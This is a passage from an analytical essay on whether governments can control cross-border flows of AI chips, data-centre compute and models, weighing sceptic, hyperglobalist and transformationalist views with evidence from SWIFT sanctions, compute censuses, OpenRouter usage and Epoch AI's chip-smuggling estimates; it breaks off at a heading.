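One way a government can exert control is through an intermediary that needs something from it. France did this without help from the United States, and the foreign direct product rule does it for chips, because foundries everywhere want to keep using American tools. Not every government has such leverage. Kenya, for example, would have no one to threaten if it wanted to stop its rivals from buying advanced chips. The sceptics' claim that governments set the terms can therefore be true of the United States but mean little for most of the world.

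Held pressed Hirst on this with the example of Zimbabwe. When officials from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank visited to renegotiate its loans, Zimbabwe refused the terms as a new form of colonisation. The officials left, and no loans came. Six weeks later Zimbabwe accepted the original terms. Hirst's view of the world economy as a game with "two-and-a-half players" already allowed for such cases, because the sceptics held that power over international trade was concentrated among a few rich states.

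The other way is cooperation. Weiss argues that international institutions mostly help states get what they already want, and cannot force them to act against their own interests. She quotes Lawrence Summers, then US Treasury Secretary, as saying that states give up power most readily where experts agree on what to do and values matter less. By that test, governments may well agree on how to check shipping papers, but they are much less likely to agree on whether Chinese companies should have the best AI chips. That question involves values and interests, and a country that earns money from data centres has interests of its own.

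The sceptics have a good reply to the claim that no government can act, but only a partial reply to the claim that the wrong government has jurisdiction. Their argument is strongest when the government that wants control also has power over a company the customer cannot do without.

### What would show that sceptics are right

Sceptics expect leaks to shrink when governments penalise intermediaries for them. If BIS heavily fined a data-centre operator for renting to a forbidden customer, other operators would probably check their customers more carefully, even in countries that never agreed to the rule. The effect would probably be strongest among operators that depend on American chips and weakest among those with another supplier.

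If the sceptics are right, companies are also likely to divide their services by country, as Yahoo could have done. A provider would offer a model in one country, withhold it in another and change its behaviour in a third to suit local law. Hyperglobalists would expect these differences to disappear as users route around them. A proxy service would settle the question in the hyperglobalists' favour if it served most of a country's users, but not if it had only a few thousand customers.

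Sceptics have to be more modest about open weights. They can predict that a ban would keep a foreign model out of banks, hospitals and large software companies, but not that it would stop everyone from obtaining it.

The sceptical case is hard to test because sceptics can blame any failure on a lack of political will. If smuggled chips keep arriving, they can say that officials did not try hard enough. Testing the claim requires measuring effort separately from results, by tracking inspectors, budgets, fines and the number of participating governments. If the flow hardly changes when all of these rise, the sceptics are wrong about that flow. If it falls, and rises again after officials lose interest, the hyperglobalists are wrong to treat it as economically inevitable.

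## A third view: interdependence strengthens some governments and weakens others

The sceptics' arguments were weakest for cases where one government wants to stop a transaction that a different government has power over. Transformationalists treat such cases as normal. They believe globalisation moves power between governments, and between governments and companies, so a country may gain influence over other countries' transactions while losing some control over its own.

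Held and colleagues, whose own account is close to this view, accept that a state still has the final legal word on its territory. But it has to work alongside trade bodies such as the World Trade Organization and multinational companies, and it is affected by decisions made on other continents. Like Krasner, they doubt that states ever had sole command at home, but they think the present scale of outside influence has no precedent. They take from the political scientist Robert Keohane the idea that sovereignty now works less as a barrier and more as something to bargain with. For example, a government that admits a foreign data centre gives up some control over what happens inside and can ask for tax revenue or computing capacity in return.

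Proponents of this view expect uneven results, with some countries drawn further into the world economy and others left at its margins. They decline to forecast where the process will end. The view is plausible, but it gives no way to predict which governments will gain.

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that the gains from interdependence go to governments with legal authority over the few points through which most of a network's traffic passes. They were arguing mainly with liberal scholars, who expected interdependence to make countries depend on one another more or less equally. Although Farrell and Newman did not present themselves as transformationalists, their theory is the most precise version of the transformationalist claim.

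### How a network gets a hub

Farrell and Newman describe a network as a set of nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties. Hubs are the nodes with far more ties than the rest. They can form without planning, because newcomers usually connect to nodes that already have many ties, where they can reach the most others. Large operators also become cheaper to use as they grow, and they learn from the extra business. Eventually a rival can succeed only if a great many users switch at about the same time, and few want to go first.

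Most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States, whose companies led the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalisation began. Farrell and Newman build on Strange's idea of structural power, but while Strange thought governments were losing authority to markets, they think companies have given a few governments a new kind of power by concentrating their traffic in these hubs.

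Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the early 1970s banks sent these instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The American bank that later became Citibank was developing a private replacement. Its competitors feared depending on that system, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973. It carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 SWIFT had itself become a hub, with some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries sending over 6.5 billion messages a year.

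### Watching and cutting off

A government with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. With SWIFT it took about ten years to develop:

- In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, on the ground that it only carried messages, like a telephone company.
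- After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could legally order SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia.
- The Treasury then used the records, in secret for several years, to trace money going to terrorists and to find connections between suspects.
- When Europeans objected on privacy grounds, the leading group in EU politics quietly accepted the programme in return for a share of what it found.

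A government can also deny others the use of a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In January 2012 an American campaign group wrote to SWIFT complaining that Iran used the network to finance its nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee approved wording that would have allowed the government to punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the EU prohibited such services, and SWIFT disconnected the banks, including Iran's central bank. SWIFT's chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". Iran made reconnection one of its main demands in the nuclear negotiations, and the eventual deal included it.

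An ordinary embargo would have hurt Iran less. If the United States and the EU had only closed their own markets, Iranian banks could have done business with banks elsewhere. Without SWIFT they had trouble dealing with almost anyone.

But cutting a country off does not guarantee that its government will change course. Western governments later removed Russian banks from SWIFT as well. According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, Russia then struggled to pay bills, its currency became volatile and it lost foreign investment, but none of this deterred its aggression. The sanctions were enforceable, so they reached the second level of control, but they did not reach the third because they failed to deter Russia.

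### Two conditions

In Farrell and Newman's theory, a government needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can use the hub.

Several governments may share jurisdiction over the same network. Farrell and Newman think that the EU would not have cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT in 2012 without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled against united European opposition because SWIFT is based near Brussels. In 2018, after leaving the nuclear deal, Washington wanted Iranian banks removed again, but the EU resisted. SWIFT removed the main Iranian institutions, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. On that occasion, at least, the threat of American sanctions mattered more than SWIFT's location.

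The condition about institutions explains why the EU has used SWIFT less than the network's location in Belgium would allow. The EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, and its members had to agree unanimously before it could act.

The same condition applied to the United States on the internet. Much of the world's data passed through American companies, and after 2001 US intelligence agencies collected it on a huge scale. But the United States seldom ordered those companies to cut off other countries, because it had few legal means to do so and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. Farrell and Newman therefore concluded that the United States could use the internet for surveillance but not to deny other countries access.

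That conclusion is now out of date for AI. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, a kind of control that Farrell and Newman thought American institutions did not allow over internet services. Their theory can accommodate this, because they say that governments may change their institutions when they see a new threat. They also thought such change would be hard, since citizens fear that a government will turn new powers on them. Predictions based on a country's current laws may therefore not hold for long.

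### Companies own the hubs

Farrell and Newman mostly assume that a company at a hub will do what its government requires. Gjesvik (2022) questioned this in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, a study of the undersea cables that carry internet traffic across the Atlantic. He attended industry conferences and interviewed 28 engineers, executives, officials and independent experts.

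He found that companies built the cables in two bursts, with different owners in each. Around 2000 the builders were mainly telephone companies, many of them recently privatised and still close to their home governments. They earned money by connecting big cities, so they had to land their cables in particular places, and for that they needed a licence, to which a government could attach conditions. One interviewee remembered a period of two or three months after a cable was completed when "you had to look away while the equipment was installed".

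The industry had built too much, and no new transatlantic cable opened between 2003 and 2015. Since then, companies such as Google and Facebook have driven construction. They want to connect their own data centres, which they can place in a wider choice of countries, and they can afford longer routes. Transatlantic cables now land in more places, including Angola, Cameroon and the Nordic countries, but their ownership has become more concentrated, with a few American companies controlling most of the investment.

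Gjesvik concludes that using such a network for political ends has become "contingent on corporate support". How much a government can do depends on four things:

- its bargaining power, since a company that can build elsewhere has less need to please it;
- whether it and the company want the same things;
- what the technology allows, because encryption makes a tapped cable much less useful;
- whether people regard its demands as legitimate, which is easier for a cable landing on its own coast than for a company's servers abroad.

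He says governments can still use the network, though with more publicity and stricter judicial oversight, and he does not claim that the companies are beyond regulation.

The Anthropic case supports only part of this. The company obeyed the order, but in a way that also cut off American customers' access. A company can obey a government and still give it a reason not to use its power.

### Which governments have hubs in AI

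The United States is the hub state for chip design and Taiwan for manufacture, though the Netherlands has authority over ASML. The foreign direct product rule also gives the United States some authority over the factories. Its position with SWIFT was similar, since SWIFT was based abroad but could not safely ignore Washington.

The United States and China are the two hub states in cloud computing, although other countries differ in how much they depend on each. They also lead in hosted models. An open-weight model has no hub once its developer has published it.

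Some AI hubs can observe less than SWIFT, which matters for the theory. Banks contact SWIFT for each payment instruction, so its records stay current. Nvidia and TSMC handle a chip once and may learn nothing about it after the first sale. The US government can therefore refuse a buyer but is badly placed to see where the chips end up, nearly the reverse of its old position on the internet. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule partly address this. Cloud companies and providers of hosted models are more like SWIFT, because they deal with their customers continuously and can record who is using how much. Governments would find those records useful, and customers in other countries have reason to worry about them.

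TSMC's customers also do not need one another the way SWIFT's do. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its easiest means of reaching thousands of other banks, so a replacement is of little use until many banks join. A Chinese chip designer that leaves TSMC needs only one other factory that can make its chips. Such a factory is extremely hard to build, but the rest of the world does not have to move to it. The lock-in that protects SWIFT therefore protects TSMC less. Farrell and Newman's 2019 case studies covered finance and the internet, and their paper cited only anecdotal evidence and unpublished research on supply chains.

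### When other countries do it too

In *The Weaponized World Economy*, their 2025 cover story for Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman argue that the United States now faces the kind of economic pressure it has used on others. They date the change to June 2025, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with China, which had earlier restricted its exports of rare earths. In their view, this was neither the American "liberation" that President Trump had promised nor the managed rivalry that the Biden administration had wanted.

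The essay is slightly at odds with the 2019 article, in which Farrell and Newman rejected Keohane and Joseph Nye's expectation that global networks would develop several hubs and become more balanced over time. If China can answer an American restriction with one of its own, the two countries depend on each other, which is closer to what Keohane and Nye described. Farrell and Newman could reply that each network still has its own hub, and that the ability of two large countries to hurt each other does not help a country without a hub. Their 2019 article had already named the EU and, increasingly, China among the few powers able to use hubs.

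### Is the theory too loose?

The British scholar Justin Rosenberg made the best known attack on the wider thesis. In a mock post-mortem in 2005, he declared that globalisation theory had died around 2000. The 2007 essay *Think before you say* summarises his objection: "globalisation" describes the changes that make societies more connected, so it cannot also explain what causes them. He also argued that capitalism had crossed borders from the start, so the large recent growth in business did not amount to a new system.

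One could go further and say that no evidence could refute transformationalism. If the theory predicts that some governments will gain and others lose, but not how things will end, then successful and failed export controls are both consistent with it. Martell's complaint that the transformationalists concede much to the sceptics in their qualifications lends some support to this objection.

Jan Aart Scholte, who took the transformationalist side against Rosenberg, replied that caution about the future is not a weakness in itself. An outcome with many causes can still have a direction. *Think before you say* adds that Rosenberg was unfair to group cautious writers with hyperglobalists, but concludes that he was right that the concept lacks explanatory power. That verdict on the general thesis seems fair, because a theory has to rule something out, even if Scholte is right that uncertainty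 is honest.

Farrell and Newman's theory can be tested. They argue that governments can exploit networks because traffic is concentrated, so they expect governments to have trouble exploiting the oil trade, which has so many sellers that no single point controls it. The theory would be wrong if governments without authority over any hub regularly managed to cut others off, or if governments that met both conditions regularly failed to.

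The theory's main weakness is its condition that a government must have adequate institutions. After any failure, a defender can say that the institutions were inadequate, much as sceptics can blame a lack of political will. A fair test requires deciding which institutions are adequate before looking at the result. The 2019 evidence is also limited for such a broad claim. Farrell and Newman call it a "plausibility probe", and the United States is the main actor in both cases.

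### Do hubs lose value when governments use them?

Farrell and Newman raise this objection themselves. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government seems to have seriously reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips. Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT after the 2014 Ukraine crisis led President Putin to say that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia reportedly became interested in a payment system with no central operator. In 2018 Germany's foreign minister began discussing separate European payment channels. The political scientist Daniel Drezner thinks American allies would do the most damage by leaving, and Farrell and Newman agree, because allies already control important hubs or could build credible alternatives.

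They reply that users stay with a hub as long as leaving costs more than staying, and leaving is usually expensive. SWIFT was still worth using against Iran in 2018, six years after the first exclusion and despite years of complaints. A government can also frighten fewer countries by using a hub against others only rarely.

Neither point settles the matter for chips. China's government can fund an alternative for many years and does not need other countries to join. But a government that only wants a lead of a few years may accept that the hub will be worth less afterwards. Whether that is sensible depends on how soon the alternative arrives and how good it is.

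### Where the three positions part

Hyperglobalists, sceptics and transformationalists can often agree on what happened in a particular case. They differ in what they expect on these questions:

- **How internationally integrated are chips, data centres and models?** Hyperglobalists expect a single world market that no country could leave without great loss. Sceptics expect national industries, two of them very large, that trade with each other. Transformationalists expect users almost everywhere and owners in very few places.
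- **Can governments stop chips?** Hyperglobalists and sceptics disagree about whether determined enforcement would work. Transformationalists would ask which government is trying, because they expect the United States to manage much more than a country with no hub.
- **Do controls reach rented compute and models?** Sceptics think they do wherever an identifiable company runs the servers, and hyperglobalists expect customers to go elsewhere. For transformationalists the answer depends on how much the operator needs something from a hub state, and on whether it cooperates.
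- **What do countries that host foreign data centres control?** Sceptics stress that the host has the land, the power supply and the police. Transformationalists expect it to share control with the operator's home government, on terms that depend on what each can offer or withhold. Hyperglobalists doubt that either government will control much, since customers can move their work elsewhere.
- **Do controls last?** Sceptics think this is up to officials, and hyperglobalists think it is not. Transformationalists also expect controls to weaken, more slowly where leaving the hub is difficult, but they think new hubs may form under other governments.

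## How internationally integrated chips, data centres and models are

Hyperglobalists expect chips, compute and models to be far more integrated across borders than sceptics do. Testing these views requires a measure of integration, and researchers have used two. Globalisation scholars describe a flow's size and reach, while economists compare the flow with what they would expect if borders made no difference.

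### Two ways to measure integration

Held and colleagues described globalisation along four dimensions:

- Extensity is how far a flow reaches, for example how many countries take part in it.
- Intensity is how large and how regular it is.
- Velocity is how fast it moves.
- Impact is how much events in one place affect people in another.

A flow can be high on one dimension and low on another. If a bank in London and a bank in New York send each other enormous sums every day, the flow is intense and fast but reaches only two countries. Hirst and Thompson's ratios of trade to national income measure only intensity, which is partly why their critics found the ratios unconvincing.

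These dimensions don't show how much trade would count as a lot. The Canadian economist John McCallum offered a standard in 1995. After allowing for economic size and distance, he found that in 1988 a Canadian province traded more than 20 times as much with another province as with an American state. This "border effect" surprised economists because few borders look easier to cross. In 2003 James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop showed that the ratio was so high partly because Canada is small. Even a modest barrier against its huge neighbour pushes a lot of Canadian trade back inside the country. They estimated that the border reduced trade between the two countries by about 44 per cent, which is still substantial.

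A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. Suppose the world makes 100 servers a year, Country A makes 40 of them, and buyers in A want 50. If those buyers did not care where a server came from, they would buy 40 per cent of their 50, or 20, at home and import the other 30. If they import only 6, a fifth of that, the border matters a great deal. If A instead made 90 of the 100 servers, its buyers would import only 5 of their 50 in a borderless world, so actual imports of 5 would mean the market is fully integrated.

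Country A imports 12 per cent of its servers in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. These raw shares are almost the same, but they lead to opposite conclusions about integration. Concentrated production is therefore not evidence against integration. The benchmark also measures integration on a scale instead of giving a yes or no answer, which partly answers Goldblatt's complaint that sceptics would accept only a perfect market as global.

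### Chips

Advanced chips come close to the second case, with Taiwan as Country A. In 2025 a team at Oxford and Aalto universities surveyed the chips that large cloud companies offer customers. Most were Nvidia's, and the vast majority came from Taiwanese factories, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Nearly every country imports nearly all its AI chips, as it would in a borderless world.

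Taiwan also appears to export almost all the chips it makes. An earlier survey, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), looked for Nvidia GPUs in the data centres of six large cloud companies. It found one location in Taiwan that offered any, and the newest GPU model there dated from 2017. Private data centres in Taiwan may have held better ones.

The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It adds up chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, then assigns the chips to owners. Google alone holds around 25 per cent of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes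 about three quarters of Google's holding to chips that it designs itself.

China holds much less. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 per cent of the world's compute and a third of China's, which implies that China had very roughly 9 per cent of the world's compute in all. China's economy is about a sixth of the world's, so it would have nearly twice as much compute if chips were spread in proportion to national income. American export controls are an obvious cause of the shortfall, but national income is a crude guide to how many AI chips a country would buy. American companies, for example, own far more compute than the United States' share of world income would predict, though no rule forces anyone else to buy less.

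The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* have gaps that matter for questions of control. They track who owns chips, but most leading AI developers rent theirs, so OpenAI's compute appears mainly under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. A significant minority of chips belong to unidentified "other" owners. The figures leave out smuggled chips, so they understate China's holdings. They also don't show where chips are located, so an American company's chips might be in Ohio or in Johor, Malaysia.

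Customs records can be misleading about where chips end up. Epoch points out that Nvidia and its competitors often deliver chips to server assemblers, who build them into machines and send them on. A chip shipped from Taiwan may therefore be recorded as an import by a country it leaves a few weeks later. Adding up such records could count the same chip twice and assign it to the wrong country.

The chip trade is unusual in having one main exporter, five dominant buyers and many countries that share the rest. This pattern is closest to what transformationalists expect. Hyperglobalists can fairly point out that no country, including the United States, makes its own supply, so Kobrin's argument that national markets have fused holds better for AI chips than for almost anything else. Sceptics can reply that the five largest owners are all subject to one government, a concentration similar to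 the one Hirst described in the world economy.

### Where the data centres are

The United States had 54 per cent of the world's hyperscale data centre capacity at the end of 2024, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Hyperscale data centres are the very large ones that the biggest cloud and internet companies run. The latest national figure is from the third quarter of 2025, when the firm's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* put the American share at 55 per cent, up from 52 per cent three years earlier.

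Twenty cities and American states hold 60 per cent of hyperscale data centre capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (August 2026). Fifteen of the 20 are in the United States, up from 13 two years earlier. Northern Virginia and the Beijing area together have 17 per cent. Capacity in Texas grew by 71 per cent in a year, about twice the worldwide rate, though Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia are also among the fastest growing places.

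Richardson and colleagues cite Synergy's figure of 54 per cent as the American share of the world's compute capacity, but it covers only one kind of data centre, at the 21 companies Synergy studies. Most of these data centres predate the AI boom, and much of their capacity stores photographs, runs online shops or streams films. The American share of AI chips alone may be higher. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites data on large GPU clusters, which Pilz and colleagues published with Epoch AI in 2025, as confirming the same pattern. The United States had roughly three quarters of the clusters' combined performance and China about 15 per cent. Those figures depend on which clusters the researchers could find, and operators have reasons to hide some of them, especially in China.

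The United States has a 55 per cent share of data centres but produces about a quarter of the world's economic output. This gap might reflect either a strong border effect or international integration. People who can use a computer from thousands of miles away have little need for one nearby, so in a borderless world companies would build wherever power and land were cheapest and their engineers could run the site well. Computing could then be even more concentrated than it is now.

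Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies. The experts thought something like this had happened with training. The first companies to train large models were American, so cloud companies put their best chips in the United States. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training work there without losing much performance, so cloud companies had little reason to build similar facilities in other countries. One expert said that cloud companies want "a few super units" in some location. Running a finished model, by contrast, favours computing near the user, because a voice assistant, for example, feels slow if it has to wait for a server on another continent. This may explain why cloud companies had spread their older, cheaper chips more evenly.

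Governments also affect where data centres are built. Another expert said that some European organisations needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe, and expected cloud companies to build data centres for them. Sceptics could count this as a case of law changing a data centre's location. Electricity shortages and objections from neighbours can also affect location, and Synergy attributes the fall of Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore in its rankings to "local constraints".

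Countries with no AI data centres can rent capacity abroad. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* describes Kenyan startups that work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then. These startups are well integrated into the world compute market, though on poor terms, and counting the data centres in Kenya would not show this.

### The two Oxford censuses

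Lehdonvirta and colleagues wanted to know which governments could regulate AI through the computers in their territory. A cloud company divides its service into regions, each a cluster of data centres near a named city, and a customer has to choose one. The researchers listed every region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each offered.

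They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 and the United States had 22, almost as many between them as the 52 in the rest of the world. The researchers sorted countries into three groups by the best chip on offer:

- The "Compute North" had chips suited to training models, the A100 or H100. It consisted of 15 countries in addition to the United States and China, and all but India were rich.
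- The "Compute South" had only the older V100, which is better suited to running models. It had 13 members, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
- The "Compute Desert" was everywhere else. It included some rich countries and all the poorest ones.

China led in the number of regions, but its equipment was older. None of its 27 regions offered an H100, while eight American regions and one in the Netherlands did. The researchers thought American export controls appeared to have worked. One expert added that a public cloud company would be unlikely to advertise smuggled chips, because Nvidia might then stop selling it legal ones, so any smuggled chips were probably in private clusters. The census is good evidence of what Chinese cloud companies could openly sell, but weak evidence of how many chips China had.

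The follow-up, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), examined how much AI compute is on each country's territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplied the chips. It added three European cloud companies to the original six, and together the nine had about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro reports that the study found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions with AI chips, China had 22 and the European Union had 27.

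Between the two censuses, the American and Chinese share of regions with AI chips fell from 49 per cent to 36 per cent. Part of the fall comes from the change in method. The second census included the European companies, which contributed six regions, and it had to count chips from firms other than Nvidia because it looked at who supplied them. But even without those six regions the share would be 38 per cent, so AI chips probably did spread to more places. In South America, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, but in 2025 Brazil was the only country with any public-cloud AI compute, either because the cloud companies withdrew the old chips or because the researchers stopped counting them.

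Ownership is more concentrated than location. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, according to The Decoder, and at least 61 of those are outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues similarly found that American companies operate nearly half of private and public projects abroad, measured by investment value.

Both censuses record whether a region offers a type of chip but not how many, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with 50,000. Cloud companies treat the quantities as confidential, and none of the ten experts would give a number. The experts generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more of any given chip, so counting regions understates American dominance. The first census also left out Google's own chips, private clusters such as Meta's, and government supercomputers.

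The line between training and running models is also a matter of judgement. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted and automated the method. It classes the V100 as good enough to adapt an existing model, but not to train one from scratch. A country in the Compute South could therefore adapt existing models as well as run them.

These sources give the United States anything from a fifth to three quarters of the world total:

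| What the researchers measured | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-cloud regions with GPUs, six companies | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Public-cloud regions with AI chips, nine companies | 2025 | 20% | 17% |
| Hyperscale data-centre capacity | Third quarter of 2025 | 55% | No figure |
| Performance of large GPU clusters | 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |

The share rises as the measure gets closer to the amount of AI computing that can be done. What Held and colleagues call the extensity of AI compute is growing, because more countries have some, but most of it remains in one country. A government may need only a modest site on its territory to inspect the AI systems local hospitals use, but to have a say over how companies train the most powerful models, it needs large clusters, which few countries have.

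The censuses therefore support transformationalists most, because location and ownership are so uneven. They also give sceptics some support, because each data centre has a fixed location where some government has power over it. Hyperglobalists have the better argument about use, because Kenyan and European developers rented computing from abroad whether or not their own countries had it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that building at home moves this dependence to another layer rather than ending it, because a national data centre built to avoid American cloud companies still relies on American chips, servers or networking.

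### Who uses whose models

People use a hosted model from abroad by sending it requests, whereas they download an open-weight model once, as a file. Customs officials record neither the requests nor the downloads, so researchers rely on private companies' records.

OpenRouter is an American service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the token requests from America went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a congressional study cited by Uren (2026) in a column for Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. If "most" refers to the requests, Chinese models received more than 30 per cent of the total. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs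 forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. They have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, and they probably care more than most about price. The data omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes open-weight models look more popular than they are. But the data also omit companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, and nobody knows which omission has the larger effect. The congressional study warns that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

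A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every American model cost 30 times as much as every open-weight one, which exaggerates the gap, the 60 per cent of tokens would account for only about 5 per cent of spending. Developers may use cheap models for large volumes of routine work and expensive ones for harder tasks. The August figure is good evidence that American developers readily use Chinese models, but weak evidence that they have given up American ones.

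Individual cases also show American use of Chinese models, without relying on OpenRouter data. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The congressional investigators questioned both companies and the delivery company DoorDash, and all three said they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Investigators noticed the three companies because they used Chinese models, so these cases show that some large American firms use them, but not how many.

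Another common measure is the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open weights. It includes users who don't use OpenRouter, and researchers can compare Chinese and American developers' shares of the total. But a single download may be used for an afternoon or for a year, by a student or by a bank, and automated systems can download the same file repeatedly. Download counts are therefore a better measure of developers' interest in a model than of how much it is used, and they often don't show which country the user is in.

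None of this measures traffic in the other direction, although American companies serve hosted models to customers in many countries. A borderless benchmark would need to compare what people in each country use with what the world's developers supply. The best available comparison is partial. American developers on OpenRouter sent a large share of their requests to foreign models even though leading domestic ones were available. That looks more like a borderless market than what McCallum found between Canada and the United States.

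Hyperglobalists can fairly claim this as their strongest evidence, because these firms are using a rival power's technology while Washington and Beijing argue about it. Sceptics can reasonably reply that no government has seriously tried to stop this flow, so it shows little about whether one could. According to The Straits Times, American officials have not restricted Chinese AI companies, and in November 2026 they were only considering whether to make firms disclose their use of Chinese models.

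Transformationalists would ask who depends on whom. The congressional study describes the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China, but Moonshot cannot take Kimi K2.5 back from Anysphere. Moonshot could stop publishing later models, and a company that built its products around yearly improvements would then have to find another supplier.

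## Whether export controls keep chips out of China

American officials have hardly tried to keep Chinese models from American users, but since 2022 they have tried hard to keep American chips out of China. Chips should be the easiest of the three flows to stop, so if the United States cannot control them, the hyperglobalists' doubts about controlling rented compute and models seem much more justified.

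### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Early American controls on China's chip industry applied either to particular companies, such as Huawei, or to the machines that make chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that covered advanced AI chips regardless of who in China was buying them. BIS (2022) justified the rule by citing the use of supercomputers in weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. The rule also required licences for goods destined for supercomputers and chip factories in China, and extended American authority to more products made abroad.

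The new product classes, which took effect on 21 October, include 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). Without 4A090, a Chinese company could have bought the same chips already installed in a server.

The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and data links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of about 5,000 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, needed a licence. Nvidia then made versions of its chips for China with slower links. One of them, the H800, was legal to sell even though it kept the H100's TPP of about 16,000, more than three times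 the threshold.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. If a company split an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,800 into two halves, each half would have a TPP of only 2,400, but a buyer could order twice as many. Each half would still have a density of 6, the same as the whole chip, and the 2023 rule covers any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips.

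Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits, and the Commerce Department restricted that one too in April 2025. Chipmakers can design a chip to fall just below any numerical threshold, so the rules capped how powerful a chip China could buy legally but did not ban all AI chips.

### Epoch AI's two models of smuggling

Nobody has counted the chips that reached China illegally. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the number separately from supply and from demand. It reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain outside China and then find a buyer inside it, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

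The first model covers diversion. Epoch built a database of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The allegations total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

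The second model covers resale. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000). For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total in this example to about 146,000. The model's median estimate for the whole period is about 700,000 H100e.

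Epoch then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 per cent of the world's compute and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

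The blend favours the lower estimate, yet it is no nearer 530,000 than 700,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very large values, which pull up their average. Averaging also narrows the interval, and Epoch may be a little too confident in the result. The narrowing is justified only if the two models' errors are independent, but five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both models rely on the same few newspapers.

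### Other estimates and records

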